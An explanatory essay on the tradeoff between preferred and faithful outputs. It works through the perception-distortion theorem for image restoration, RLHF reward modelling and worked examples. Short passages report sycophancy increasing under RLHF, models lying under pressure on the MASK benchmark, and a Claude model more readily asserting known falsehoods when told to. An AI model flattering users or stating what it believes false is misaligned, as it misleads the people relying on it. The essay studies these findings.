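# Is there a provable tradeoff between preferred outputs and faithful outputs?

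## What "preferred", "faithful" and "provable tradeoff" mean

People who build chatbots and image-restoration software usually want outputs that users like, or at least take for the real thing, and that are faithful, meaning they match the truth as far as the available evidence supports it. These goals often seem compatible, but Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that past a certain point, restored images can look more genuine only by becoming less accurate. Whether a similar theorem applies to language models, and to the agents built from them, depends heavily on definitions, because "preferred" and "faithful" each cover several different quantities, and a proof about one pair need not apply to another.

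The question matters in practice because human ratings still shape the leading systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, observe that sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false or unsupported belief, often increases during the training stage that uses such ratings. If approval and faithfulness can both be maximized at once, sycophancy is a training failure that developers could fix without losing any approval. If they can't, developers have to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and they would still have to decide this with a larger model if the raters and evidence stayed the same.

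### Two senses of "preferred"

In image restoration, a preferred output is one that passes for genuine. Blau and Michaeli measure this by comparing the distribution of a program's outputs with the distribution of real images. They call the result perceptual quality; "realism" is a plainer name. Realism in this sense is a property of all the program's outputs taken together, not of a single image. A program that returns the same sharp holiday photograph for every blurred input has very poor realism, even though each output looks natural, because its outputs don't vary as real images do. A program that ignores its input and returns a random real photograph has perfect realism but is useless for restoration.

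Measuring realism requires a divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are the same and positive when they differ. Suppose a signal's true value is −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, and a restoration program outputs −1 half the time and 1 the other half, but never 0. Three divergences are common in this literature, and they measure this mismatch differently.

- Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Here the event is "the value is 0" and the gap is 0.2. Blau and Michaeli relate this number to a guessing game: an ideal observer who sees one item, equally likely to be genuine or the program's, identifies its origin with probability one half plus half the total variation. That comes to 60% here, against 50% for a coin toss.
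- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, where the average runs over draws from one of the distributions. It depends on which one. If the draws come from the program, the result is log(0.5/0.4), about 0.22. If they come from the genuine signal, the result is infinite, because the genuine signal sometimes takes a value that the program never outputs.
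- Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a total of 0.2 by one unit does it, so the distance is 0.2. Unlike the other two it takes account of near misses: a program that always output 1.01 in place of 1 would hardly move the Wasserstein distance, while total variation would count every such output as a complete miss.

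Language-model developers, however, usually use "preference" to mean approval, the score that a human rater, or a model trained on human ratings, gives to a single output. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way of training for approval, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a base model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate good example answers. Human labelers compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. They then adjust the language model's policy, the partly random rule that determines its response, so that its responses get higher scores.

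Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose, usually the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden score and assumes that a labeler comparing two responses picks the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. The labeler picks the first response 50% of the time if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Because the formula uses only differences, adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it isn't the probability that the response is true.

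Developers rarely maximise the score outright, since the policy could then drift into strange text for which the reward model is a poor guide. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, namely the KL divergence between the new policy and the base policy, divided by a constant β. As Shapira and colleagues note, the best policy under this penalty has a simple form. One multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(β × score) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base model gives some response 20% of the time, and that response scores one point more than everything else. At β = 1 its share rises to 40%, and at β = 3 to 83%. So β measures optimization pressure, i.e. how strongly training pushes the policy toward high approval. (Zeng and colleagues write the same constant the other way up, so that a large value means weak pressure.)

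Best-of-N selection pushes outputs toward higher reward without retraining. The system draws N responses from the base model, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest scorer. The same response that the base model produces 20% of the time has a 59% chance of appearing in four draws and a 97% chance in sixteen. Only the ranking affects which response is returned, so a lead of a hundredth of a point has the same effect as a lead of ten points. Under the KL penalty, the size of the lead matters a great deal.

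Unlike approval, realism also can't be calculated one response at a time. A policy's average approval is the sum of its responses' scores, each weighted by how often the policy gives that response. But whether one more portrait makes a program's output more realistic depends on how many portraits it already produces.

### Three targets of faithfulness

An output can be faithful to the truth, to the evidence or to the system's own belief. Image researchers measure faithfulness to the truth by computing distortion, the average error between the output and the original image under a chosen measure such as squared error. Lower distortion means greater faithfulness in this sense.

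In text, a claim can easily be true without being supported by the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BBC article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One summarizer wrote of the "2016 London mayoral election". The year is correct, but the article never mentions it, so the detail is unfaithful to the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions when they are true, though they report no consensus among researchers on this point. In their study, human annotators checked summaries of 500 articles and found that over 90% of the material that went beyond the source was wrong. The summarizers of 2020 were weak by present standards, so that figure is weak evidence about current models.

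In the opposite case, the source is mistaken. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built 940 pairs of documents from shared templates. In each pair, one document makes a claim that language models accept and the other makes a conflicting claim. The model is asked to summarize, so it should report what the document claims, even if the claim is false. A summary that quietly corrects a false claim is therefore true but unfaithful. Every aligned model they tested reported the conflicting claims less faithfully than the accepted ones.

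When the task is to answer a question about the world, an answer is faithful if it matches what the evidence supports, which is slightly different from repeating a source. The evidence seldom settles the question, so what it supports is a posterior, meaning the probability of each possible truth given the evidence. Suppose a signal is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a sensor adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation one. If the sensor reads 0.5, the posterior is 73% for 1 and 27% for −1. An answer of "certainly 1" overstates that evidence even when the signal is 1.

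The system's own belief is the hardest target to define, because people disagree about whether language models believe anything. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) adopt a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms and once in a scenario that rewards a falsehood, such as writing a misleading press statement. They count a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, and an inaccuracy if the belief contradicts the facts. A model can commit either fault without the other. Among 27 models from early 2025 or before, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Those scores are now out of date, but they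 show that progress on one target can go along with decline on another.

Anthropic draws a similar distinction. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, ties being "truthful" to what Claude believes and being "calibrated" to evidence and sound reasoning. The company's test results for Claude Mythos 5.1 show that whether training has made a model "more faithful" depends on what it is supposed to be faithful to. The model was more faithful to the evidence in that it misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages less than previous models did. On factual questions without access to documents, it gave both more correct and more incorrect answers than Claude Mythos 5. It was also more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

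Some researchers use "faithful" in a separate sense, for written reasoning that reflects the process that produced the model's answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that many people confuse this with faithfulness to the input. An answer can match its evidence perfectly while the reasoning misdescribes how the model reached it.

### What would count as a provable tradeoff

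Given a measure for each goal, every policy can be plotted as a point on a chart, for example with average error on the horizontal axis and divergence from genuine outputs on the vertical axis. The attainable set contains every point that some policy can reach using only the evidence, even if nobody has built that policy or has the resources to build it. The frontier is the edge of this set where one goal can improve only if the other gets worse. A strict conflict exists when no attainable policy is best on both goals. The same definitions apply when the vertical axis shows average approval, where higher is better.

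Blau and Michaeli describe the frontier with a function P(D), the smallest divergence from genuine images that any policy can achieve while keeping its average error at or below D. They prove that P(D) never rises as D grows. Every policy that meets one limit on error also meets any higher limit, so raising D can't increase the smallest achievable divergence. Taken alone, this result is much weaker than it sounds, because the same argument works for any two goals, including two that agree completely, in which case the curve is flat.

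The curve can be flat. One example is the earlier signal that is −1 or 1 with equal probability, with error measured as the share of wrong outputs. The most accurate policy outputs 1 when the sensor reading is positive and −1 when it is negative, and it is wrong about 16% of the time. By symmetry, it outputs each value half the time, just as the genuine signal does, so its realism is perfect and the curve is zero throughout. Blau and Michaeli mention this case.

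Now let the signal also take the value 0 a fifth of the time, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. A reading near zero still slightly favours −1 or 1 over 0, because those values are more common to begin with. The most accurate policy therefore never outputs 0, and an ideal observer can tell its outputs from the genuine signal 60% of the time. Any policy that restores the missing zeros makes more errors, so the conflict is strict. It differs from the flat case in the height at which the curve starts, because the policy with the least error has a divergence above zero, although other policies reach zero.

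A theorem may show that two goals conflict in every problem of some broad class or, more weakly, only when a stated condition holds, for instance that raters prefer agreement. Measurements of existing systems are a different kind of evidence. Blau and Michaeli say that one algorithm dominates another if it does better on both goals, and that an algorithm is admissible within a group if nothing in the group dominates it. An admissible algorithm may still be far from the frontier. If no chatbot on a chart of twenty is both the most approved and the most faithful, that may be because no such system can exist, or because nobody has built it yet.

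### A running example

A small example is enough to work through most of the arguments by hand. A user asks a question with two possible answers, A and B. The system's evidence, perhaps a few documents that disagree, makes A 70% likely and B 30% likely. The system can reply "A", "B" or "70% A".

We treat the replies as probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.7 that A is correct. The truth is 1 if A is correct and 0 if B is. The squared error is the squared difference between the reply and the truth, and the expected squared error averages this over the two cases, weighted by the posterior.

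| Reply | Squared error if A is true (70%) | Squared error if B is true (30%) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| "B" | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| "70% A" | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

A policy may also pick among the replies at random, in which case its expected error is the average of their errors, weighted by the probability of picking each one. To measure realism, we compare the replies with a record of correct answers to many questions like this one, in which 70% of the answers are "A" and 30% are "B". To measure approval, a rater scores each reply, and the scores depend on what that rater knows and likes.

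## The perception-distortion theorem for restored images

Blau and Michaeli treat restoration as estimating an image that the program can't see. The original image, X, is a random draw from the distribution of natural images. Noise, blur or a loss of resolution turns X into a degraded observation, Y, and the program computes an estimate, X̂, from Y alone. The program may use randomness, so the same Y can lead to different estimates. It can use anything it has learned about natural images in general, but its only information about this particular image is Y. Formally, X and X̂ are assumed to be independent given Y, which later papers such as *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) state explicitly. If a program could also look up the original in an archive, the archive would have to count as part of Y.

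Distortion is the expected value of Δ(X, X̂), where Δ is any rule for comparing an estimate X̂ with its original X. Realism is measured by the divergence d(p_X, p_X̂) between the distribution of genuine images and the distribution of estimates over all observations. Both are marginal distributions, so they describe how often each image occurs but not which estimate belongs to which original. If cats and dogs are equally common among the originals, a program that restores every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat can have perfect realism despite very high distortion.

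### What the best observer can detect

Researchers often test realism by asking people whether an image is real or the output of a program. In the earlier guessing game, the observer sees a real or restored image with equal probability. The ideal observer knows both distributions exactly, so the best strategy is to name whichever source produces the image more often. If a real image is x with probability p(x) and a restored image is x with probability q(x), the probability that the observer sees x and guesses correctly is ½ max(p(x), q(x)). The success rate is the sum of this over all x.

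The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Summed over all x, the averages come to 1 and the half-gaps come to the total variation. The success rate is half the sum of the larger probabilities, so it equals ½ + ½ × total variation. *Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures* (2018) gives the same identity in terms of the error rate, ½(1 − total variation). In the earlier example, the genuine signal has probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the program outputs −1 and 1 half the time each. The larger probabilities are therefore 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 1.2, and half of that is the 60% success rate.

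A human rater can't beat this ideal observer and will usually do worse, so images that fool people may still have a large total variation distance from real ones. The observer also judges one image at a time, without seeing the original or the degraded version. It could therefore never catch the program that swaps cats and dogs, though a rater who could compare the blurred photograph with the restored one might.

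### Why the most accurate estimates look wrong

Suppose a sensor adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation one to the earlier three-valued signal. The estimate with the least expected squared error is the posterior mean, the average of the possible true values weighted by their posterior probabilities. A sensor reading of 0.5 makes the value 1 about 54% likely, 0 about 27% and −1 about 20%, so the posterior mean is 0.34, a value the genuine signal never takes. Except when the reading is exactly zero, every output falls strictly between the genuine values, so the total variation is 1 and the ideal observer is always right. The same averaging blurs photographs, because the average of many sharp images that could explain the observation is usually not sharp.

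Squared error rewards averaging, which could explain this result, so Blau and Michaeli repeat the exercise with the share of wrong outputs as the error measure. The best policy is now to output the most probable value, which is always one that the signal can take. At a reading of y, the ratio of the posterior probabilities of 1 and 0 is (p₁/p₀) × exp(y − ½), where p₁ and p₀ are their probabilities before any reading. With p₁ = 40% and p₀ = 20%, the ratio is 2 × 0.61, or 1.21, at y = 0, and it grows with y. So 1 is more probable than 0 for every reading from zero upwards, and by symmetry −1 is more probable than 0 for every reading below zero. The policy therefore never outputs 0. This happens whenever log(p₁/p₀) is above ½, i.e. whenever 1 and −1 are each at least 1.65 times as common as 0.

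This policy is wrong 32.7% of the time. It misses all the zeros, which account for 20 percentage points, and about 16% of the other signals, which account for the remaining 12.7. A program could restore the missing zeros by outputting 0 whenever the reading is within about 0.37 of zero and otherwise following the sign of the reading. Its outputs would then match the true proportions of 40%, 20% and 40% exactly, but it would be wrong 35.4% of the time. Perfect realism therefore requires a higher error rate here, though the increase is less than three percentage points.

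### The shape of the curve

Theorem 3 in the extended version of Blau and Michaeli's paper describes the shape of P(D), the smallest divergence d(p_X, p_X̂) achievable with an expected error of at most D. The curve never rises as D grows, because a looser limit only adds policies to choose from. For most common divergences, the curve is also convex, which means that between any two of its points it never lies above the straight line joining them.

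The proof of convexity mixes policies and closely follows a standard proof in the theory of data compression. It starts with two policies, which achieve the smallest possible divergence under error limits D₁ and D₂ respectively. A third policy chooses between them at random for each observation, using the first with probability λ and the second otherwise.

1. The expected error of the mixed program is the weighted average of the two policies' errors, so it is at most λD₁ + (1 − λ)D₂. This step uses the assumption that the estimate depends on the truth only through Y.
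2. The distribution of its outputs is the same weighted mix of the two output distributions.
3. Suppose the divergence is convex in its second argument, meaning that a mix of two output distributions is never further from the genuine one than the weighted average of their separate divergences. Then the mixed program's divergence is at most λP(D₁) + (1 − λ)P(D₂).
4. The mixed program is only one of the policies allowed at the limit λD₁ + (1 − λ)D₂. The best of them does at least as well, so P(λD₁ + (1 − λ)D₂) is at most λP(D₁) + (1 − λ)P(D₂), which is the definition of a convex curve.

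Total variation and KL divergence both satisfy the condition in step 3. If a divergence doesn't, the curve still never rises, but it may not be convex.

Theorem 3 makes no assumptions about the error measure Δ, and Blau and Michaeli conclude that a tradeoff exists for every error measure. The theorem alone doesn't show this, because a flat line, which would mean no tradeoff, is also convex. *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal* more carefully concludes only that better realism "may" reduce accuracy.

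Because the curve is convex, however, whether a tradeoff exists depends only on the curve's value at the lowest achievable error. A program that ignores Y and draws a random genuine image has perfect realism, so the curve reaches zero somewhere as long as that program's expected error is finite. A convex curve that starts above zero and ends at zero must fall steadily until it gets there. So if none of the most accurate policies has perfect realism, every gain in realism along the frontier reduces accuracy. If one of them does, there is no conflict.

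### Where the conflict comes from

The first version of the paper established this starting height only by example. The extended version adds two theorems about error measures that are "distribution preserving" for a given restoration problem, meaning that the policy with the least expected error also has perfect realism. A measure is *stably* distribution preserving if this remains true after any small change in the joint distribution of originals and observations. Developers never know that distribution exactly, so they couldn't rely on a property that a small change would destroy.

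A degradation is non-invertible if some observations leave a range of originals possible. By Theorem 1, if the degradation is non-invertible and only one policy attains the least expected error, the error measure cannot be stably distribution preserving. The proof starts from the fact that a program can minimize its error separately for each observation Y, using only the posterior for that Y, regardless of how common Y is. So if some observations become more frequent while each posterior stays the same, the most accurate policy doesn't change. The distributions of genuine images and of outputs do change, and they can stay equal to each other under every such shift only if the policy's outputs match the posterior at each observation, which means the most accurate policy would have to draw its answer at random from the posterior.

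That leads to a contradiction. A policy with the least expected error can give positive probability only to estimates that tie for the lowest expected error at that observation. If it draws from a posterior that covers many originals, all of those originals must tie. But then a policy that returned only some of them would do equally well, so the most accurate policy would not be unique.

For the signal that is −1 or 1 with equal probability, following the sign of the reading gives both the fewest wrong outputs and perfect realism. If a tenth of the observations are replaced with readings of exactly 0.5, for which the posterior probability of 1 is 73%, this policy outputs 1 for all of them. Its share of 1s rises to 55%, while the true share rises only to 52.3%, so realism is no longer perfect. The difference is small, and an ideal observer trying to tell outputs from true signals would be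 right only 51.3% of the time. Theorem 1 shows that the conflict can't be dependably avoided, but it sets no minimum on the conflict's size.

Under squared error, the conflict is strict in every problem where the evidence doesn't settle the truth, provided the program may output any value. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, use the fact that the least possible squared error equals the variance of the truth minus the variance of the posterior mean. If the evidence leaves any doubt, this error is above zero, so the most accurate estimates vary less than genuine images do and can't have the same distribution.

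Theorem 2 gives a much weaker result for ties. If several policies share the least expected error, at least one of them lacks perfect realism. Suppose the evidence in the running example made A and B equally likely, and the system could reply only "A" or "B". Every policy would then have an expected error of 0.5. Always replying "A" would be unrealistic, but picking each answer half the time would match the record of correct answers and be just as accurate. A developer who trained for accuracy alone might end up with the unrealistic policy, but nothing would force that outcome, so there would be no strict conflict between accuracy and realism.

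### The running example on the curve

Suppose again that the evidence makes A 70% likely and the system can reply only "A" or "B". It replies "A" with probability q. It is wrong 30% of the time when it says "A" and 70% of the time when it says "B", so its expected error is 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q), or 0.7 − 0.4q. In the record of correct answers to questions like this one, 70% are "A", so the total variation, P, is the gap between q and 0.7.

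On the frontier, q runs from 0.7 to 1, and P = q − 0.7. Putting q = 0.7 + P into the formula for the error gives

error = 0.42 − 0.4P.

| Policy | Expected error | Total variation | Best observer's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "A" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 65% |
| "A" 85% of the time, "B" 15% | 0.36 | 0.15 | 57.5% |
| "A" 70% of the time, "B" 30% | 0.42 | 0 | 50% |
| "A" 40% of the time, "B" 60% | 0.54 | 0.30 | 65% |

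The policy in the last row says "A" too rarely, so a developer could make it both more accurate and more realistic by raising q. Once q reaches 0.7, improving one means worsening the other, and each extra 0.1 of realism lowers accuracy by 0.04.

This conflict depends on the mix of questions in the record. Suppose that, given the evidence, A has a 70% chance of being correct on half of the questions, and B has a 70% chance on the other half. A system that always gives the likelier answer says "A" half the time, and A is correct half the time. Its error is still 0.30, but its realism is perfect because the excess of "A" on some questions cancels the excess of "B" on others. If the mix changes so that 60% of the questions favour A, the system says "A" 60% of the time while A is correct 54% of the time, so the conflict between low error and realism returns.

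If the system may also reply "70% A", as in the original version of the example, the frontier has a bend. That reply has the lowest expected squared error, 0.21, but it never appears in the record of correct answers, so a system that always gives it has a total variation of 1. The best compromise between the extremes is to say "A" 70% of the time and "70% A" the other 30%, with an error of 0.273 and a total variation of 0.3. Moving from the fully realistic policy to this compromise lowers the error by 0.147 and raises the total variation by 0.3. Moving from the compromise to always saying "70% A" lowers the error by only another 0.063 and raises the total variation by another 0.7. Blau and Michaeli point out that, because of convexity, a small further gain in accuracy can generally require a large loss of realism when a program is already very accurate.

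### Posterior sampling and the factor of two

The most accurate reply in that example has an error of 0.21, and the fully realistic policy has twice that, 0.42. By Theorem 4, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. The proof uses a policy called posterior sampling, in which the program draws its estimate at random from the posterior given its observation. In the running example, posterior sampling means replying "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time.

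Posterior sampling has perfect realism because the posteriors, averaged over all observations, equal the distribution of genuine images. For any given observation, the truth and the estimate are independent draws from the same posterior, so their expected squared difference is twice the posterior's variance. The posterior mean's expected squared error is the variance itself, so posterior sampling has twice the error at every observation and therefore overall. No policy has a lower squared error than the posterior mean, so perfect realism is achievable with at most twice the minimum squared error.

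Engineers usually report squared error on a logarithmic scale called the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where doubling the squared error lowers the ratio by about 3 decibels. The same doubling increases the root-mean-square error (RMSE) by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

Perfect realism can often be achieved with far less added error than posterior sampling produces. Blau and Michaeli consider a normally distributed signal with variance 1, observed through noise of equal variance. The most accurate estimate is half the reading, with a squared error of 0.5, but its outputs have a variance of only 0.5. Multiplying the reading by 0.71 instead restores the signal's variance, which gives perfect realism and raises the squared error only to 0.59. Posterior sampling would have an error of 1. With a noise variance of 9, the minimum error is 0.9 and this kind of rescaling raises it to 1.37, so the penalty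 grows from 17% to 52% as the noise increases.

Freirich and colleagues derive the exact tradeoff curve for squared error and Wasserstein distance. They also report that posterior sampling is the best fully realistic policy when the evidence determines some components of the signal exactly and gives no information about the rest. The running example fits this description, since every question carries the same 70/30 evidence, so nothing distinguishes the questions where A is right from those where B is. Freirich and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in practical restoration. Many current image programs aim to sample from the posterior so that their outputs look natural and varied, but they could often achieve the same realism with less error.

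### Restoring noisy digits

Blau and Michaeli first test the theory on a problem where they know the distribution of originals. They use 54,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,400 blank images, each 28 pixels square, and add random noise at three strengths. Because the set of possible originals is finite, they can calculate both the posterior mean and the most probable original.

The posterior mean is blurry at every noise level, while the originals are purely black and white. Choosing the most probable original avoids blur but favors blank squares. Blanks make up one eleventh of the collection, whereas each individual digit image has a probability of one in 59,400. A blank's prior probability is therefore 5,400 times that of any particular handwritten 7, so a digit is chosen only if it fits the noisy observation much better than the blank does. As the noise grows, fit matters less, and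 more of the restored pictures are blank. Unlike in the three-valued example, where common values crowded out a rare one, the digits crowded out here are together ten times as common as the blank that replaces them.

For the middle noise level, they also trained a series of neural networks that trade accuracy for realism to different degrees. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network restores images and a second, the critic, is trained to distinguish restored images from genuine ones. The restoring network minimizes its squared error plus λ times a penalty that depends on how well the critic separates the two. In the version they used, the critic's final score also estimates the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of restored and genuine images. Raising λ from 0 to 0.3 gradually changed the restored images from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate,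 and the networks' points on the chart form a falling curve.

One of these networks produced images with the same squared error as the most probable original, but they looked far more realistic. The most-probable rule, which was very popular in image restoration, was therefore well away from this frontier. The network's images were also nearly as realistic as a random genuine digit, with much less error. The trained networks only approximate the theoretical curve. At its accurate end they come very close to the posterior mean, which is known to be optimal, but elsewhere there is no exact curve to compare them with.

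### Sixteen programs on one chart

Blau and Michaeli compared 16 existing programs for super-resolution, the task of enlarging a small image and filling in plausible detail, by plotting each program's distortion against its realism. The test images were photographs from BSD100, a standard collection, that had been shrunk by a factor of four. They used six measures of distortion, all of which compare an output with the original. RMSE compares pixels; SSIM, MS-SSIM, IFC and VIF compare structure or visual information; and the sixth compares features that a neural network called VGG extracts from the two images. They measured realism with NIQE, which doesn't use the original and scores an image by how far its statistics depart from those of natural photographs.

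Among programs far from the best attainable combinations of distortion and realism, those with lower distortion also tended to produce more realistic images. Near the limit of what any program had achieved, those with lower distortion produced less natural-looking images. Both patterns fit a frontier, since better engineering can improve a poor program on both measures, and the two goals conflict only when there is no more room to improve both. Someone who had compared only the weaker programs might have concluded that minimizing error was enough.

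The most realistic programs had an RMSE nearly √2 times that of the most accurate ones, which is about the increase that posterior sampling causes. The tradeoff was milder under measures that track image content more closely, such as the VGG-based one, so choosing such a measure can reduce the conflict.

The comparison measures realism imperfectly because NIQE scores images one at a time, while the theorem concerns the whole distribution of outputs. A program that returned the same sharp photograph for every input could get an excellent NIQE score. The general pattern held when Blau and Michaeli replaced NIQE with three other measures, but programs that left cross-hatching on their outputs did well on some measures and badly on others.

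Blau, Mechrez and colleagues followed this up with a public contest and human raters in *2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution* (2018). Twenty-one teams enlarged 100 test photographs by a factor of four, competing for the best realism under one of three limits on RMSE. The organizers scored realism with an index that combined NIQE and a second measure. Lower index scores were better.

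| Limit on RMSE | RMSE of the winning entry | Its realism index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 11.48 | 2.71 |
| 12.5 | 12.40 | 2.20 |
| 16 | 15.30 | 1.98 |

The second winner had 0.92 more error than the first, and its index was better by 0.51. The third had 2.90 more error than the second, but its index was better by only 0.22. One would expect these diminishing gains from a convex curve, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to this index.

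Thirty-five people then rated the outputs of the ten best entries and two older programs on a four-point scale from "definitely fake" to "definitely real", without seeing the originals. Across the ten entries, their average ratings agreed well with the index (a rank correlation of 0.83), though the index was less reliable at ranking entries within the same error limit. Raters mostly called the outputs of EDSR, one of the most accurate programs of the time, "definitely fake". No program got a large share of "definitely real" votes.

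Several entries under the loosest limit beat earlier realism-focused programs on both error and realism, so those earlier programs were well short of the frontier. Results also varied between photographs. On a picture of a building, EDSR's output was pleasing, while the entries tuned for realism distorted the structure. The entries tuned for realism did better on carved stone, which has a fine, irregular texture. Researchers still use the same framework. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), for example, uses the distortion-perception curve as its reference for restoration methods.

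## How large the price is, and what changes it

Blau and Michaeli showed that perfect realism requires at most twice the minimum squared error, but the actual increase depends on the problem. Freirich and colleagues found an exact formula for this increase, using squared error to measure accuracy and the Wasserstein-2 distance to measure realism. This distance averages squared moves and then takes the square root, so it penalizes long moves more heavily than the plain Wasserstein distance does.

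Let D* be the least possible squared error, which the posterior mean achieves, and let P* be the Wasserstein-2 distance between the posterior mean's outputs and genuine signals. The least squared error of any program whose outputs lie within a distance P of genuine signals is

D(P) = D* + (max(P* − P, 0))².

If P is at least P*, the posterior mean already meets the limit, so the realism requirement adds no error. Below P*, the extra error is (P* − P)². Each further improvement in realism therefore adds more error than the last one of the same size. Lowering P from P* to P*/2 adds a quarter of the error that lowering it to zero would add. The formula holds for any signal with finite variance and any degradation, and it depends on the problem only through D* and P*.

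### Why the curve has this shape

The proof has a lower bound and a construction that reaches it. The lower bound takes three steps.

1. Any program's squared error equals D* plus the average squared distance between its outputs and the posterior mean. Given the observation, the truth differs from the posterior mean by zero on average, and this difference is independent of any randomness in the program, so the cross term vanishes. No program can change D*, so only the distance from the posterior mean matters.
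2. That average squared distance is at least the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the distribution of the outputs and the distribution of the posterior means, because the Wasserstein-2 distance uses the cheapest possible pairing of the two.
3. These distances obey the triangle inequality. The posterior means lie P* away from genuine signals, so outputs within P of genuine signals must lie at least P* − P from the posterior means. The squared error is therefore at least D* + (P* − P)².

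Averaging the outputs of two programs for the same observation reaches this bound. One program outputs the posterior mean. The other is the most accurate of the perfectly realistic programs, and its outputs lie at a root-mean-square distance of P* from the posterior mean. If the posterior mean has a weight of P/P*, the average lies P* − P from the posterior mean and P from the realistic output, so it meets both limits exactly. The same two programs can reach every point on the curve with different weights.

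The running example shows how much this depends on the measure of realism. Suppose the system may state any probability, and we average the most accurate reply, "70% A", with each reply from the perfectly realistic policy. The resulting policy says "85% A" 70% of the time and "35% A" 30% of the time, with an error of 0.26. By Wasserstein-2 distance, this policy is halfway to perfect realism. By total variation, it is completely unrealistic, because neither reply appears in the record of correct answers.

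The reverse happens with the best compromise under total variation, which output "A" 70% of the time and "70% A" otherwise. Its error was 0.273, while other policies at the same Wasserstein-2 distance from the record had an error of 0.216. A policy can therefore be on one frontier but well short of another, even when both use the same error measure and evidence.

### How the price depends on the evidence

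For the earlier normally distributed signal, with signal and noise variances of 1, D* is 0.50. The posterior mean's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.707, compared with 1 for the signal. The Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions with the same mean is the difference between their standard deviations, so P* is 0.293. Making the outputs match the signal's distribution adds at least the square of P*, 0.086, to the error, which brings it to 0.586. Posterior sampling has an error of 1.00, so it adds almost six times as much error as necessary. Reducing the distance by only half gives an error of 0.52.

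In this family of problems, perfect realism raises the minimum error by a fraction (1 − c)/(1 + c), where c is the correlation between the signal and the reading. Here c is 0.707, so the increase is 17%. If the noise variance falls to 0.1, c rises to 0.95 and the increase is 2.4%. If the reading tells us nothing about the signal, c is zero and the error doubles. A more accurate reading therefore lowers both the minimum error and the percentage that realism adds to it.

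Freirich and colleagues also tested the blending rule on 12 super-resolution programs and the BSD100 photographs. They took weighted averages of the outputs of EDSR, the most accurate program, and ESRGAN, a program tuned for realism. The blends came closer to the theoretical curve than the other programs did. One blend, with 12% of the weight on EDSR, had nearly the same RMSE as SRGAN, an older program (18.15 against 18.09), and better realism. The comparison used only the means and covariances of small image patches and treated EDSR's output as the true posterior mean, so the curve was an estimate.

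A single trained network can also cover the range of tradeoffs. *Flow Map Denoisers* proves that changing one of the network's settings traces the optimal curve exactly for normally distributed signals with equal variance in every direction. For photographs of faces, changing the same setting gave a smooth tradeoff, but there is no proof that this tradeoff is optimal.

### Matching the posterior for each input

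So far, realism has meant that the outputs as a whole resemble genuine signals. A stricter test shows the observer the degraded input alongside the output. To pass it perfectly, the program's outputs for each input must follow the posterior distribution of signals given that input. Researchers measure the shortfall with a conditional divergence, which compares the two distributions for each input and averages the result over inputs.

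Posterior sampling is the only policy with perfect conditional realism, so requiring such realism exactly doubles the minimum squared error. In the normal example, the added error rises from 0.086 to 0.50, for a total error of 1.00.

The stricter test can also create a conflict where there was none. In the earlier mix, where the evidence gives A a 70% chance on half of the questions and B a 70% chance on the other half, a system that always gives the more likely answer is wrong 30% of the time and has perfect overall realism. But an observer who sees the evidence would notice that the system never says "B" when the evidence favors A. To pass the stricter test, the system must give the less likely answer 30% of the time on every question, which raises its error rate to 42%.

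Outputs can have both perfect conditional realism and the least error only if, at practically every observation, all the truths that remain possible would tie for the lowest expected error if given as outputs. This follows from the tie argument in the proof of Blau and Michaeli's Theorem 1.

Under conditional realism, the curve still never rises, and it is still convex for the usual divergences, because the mixing argument works at each observation separately. The quadratic formula keeps its form, with √D* in place of P*, if P is the root-mean-square of the distances at individual observations. Since P* is never larger than √D*, conditional realism always adds at least as much distortion as unconditional realism.

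### Realism as added uncertainty

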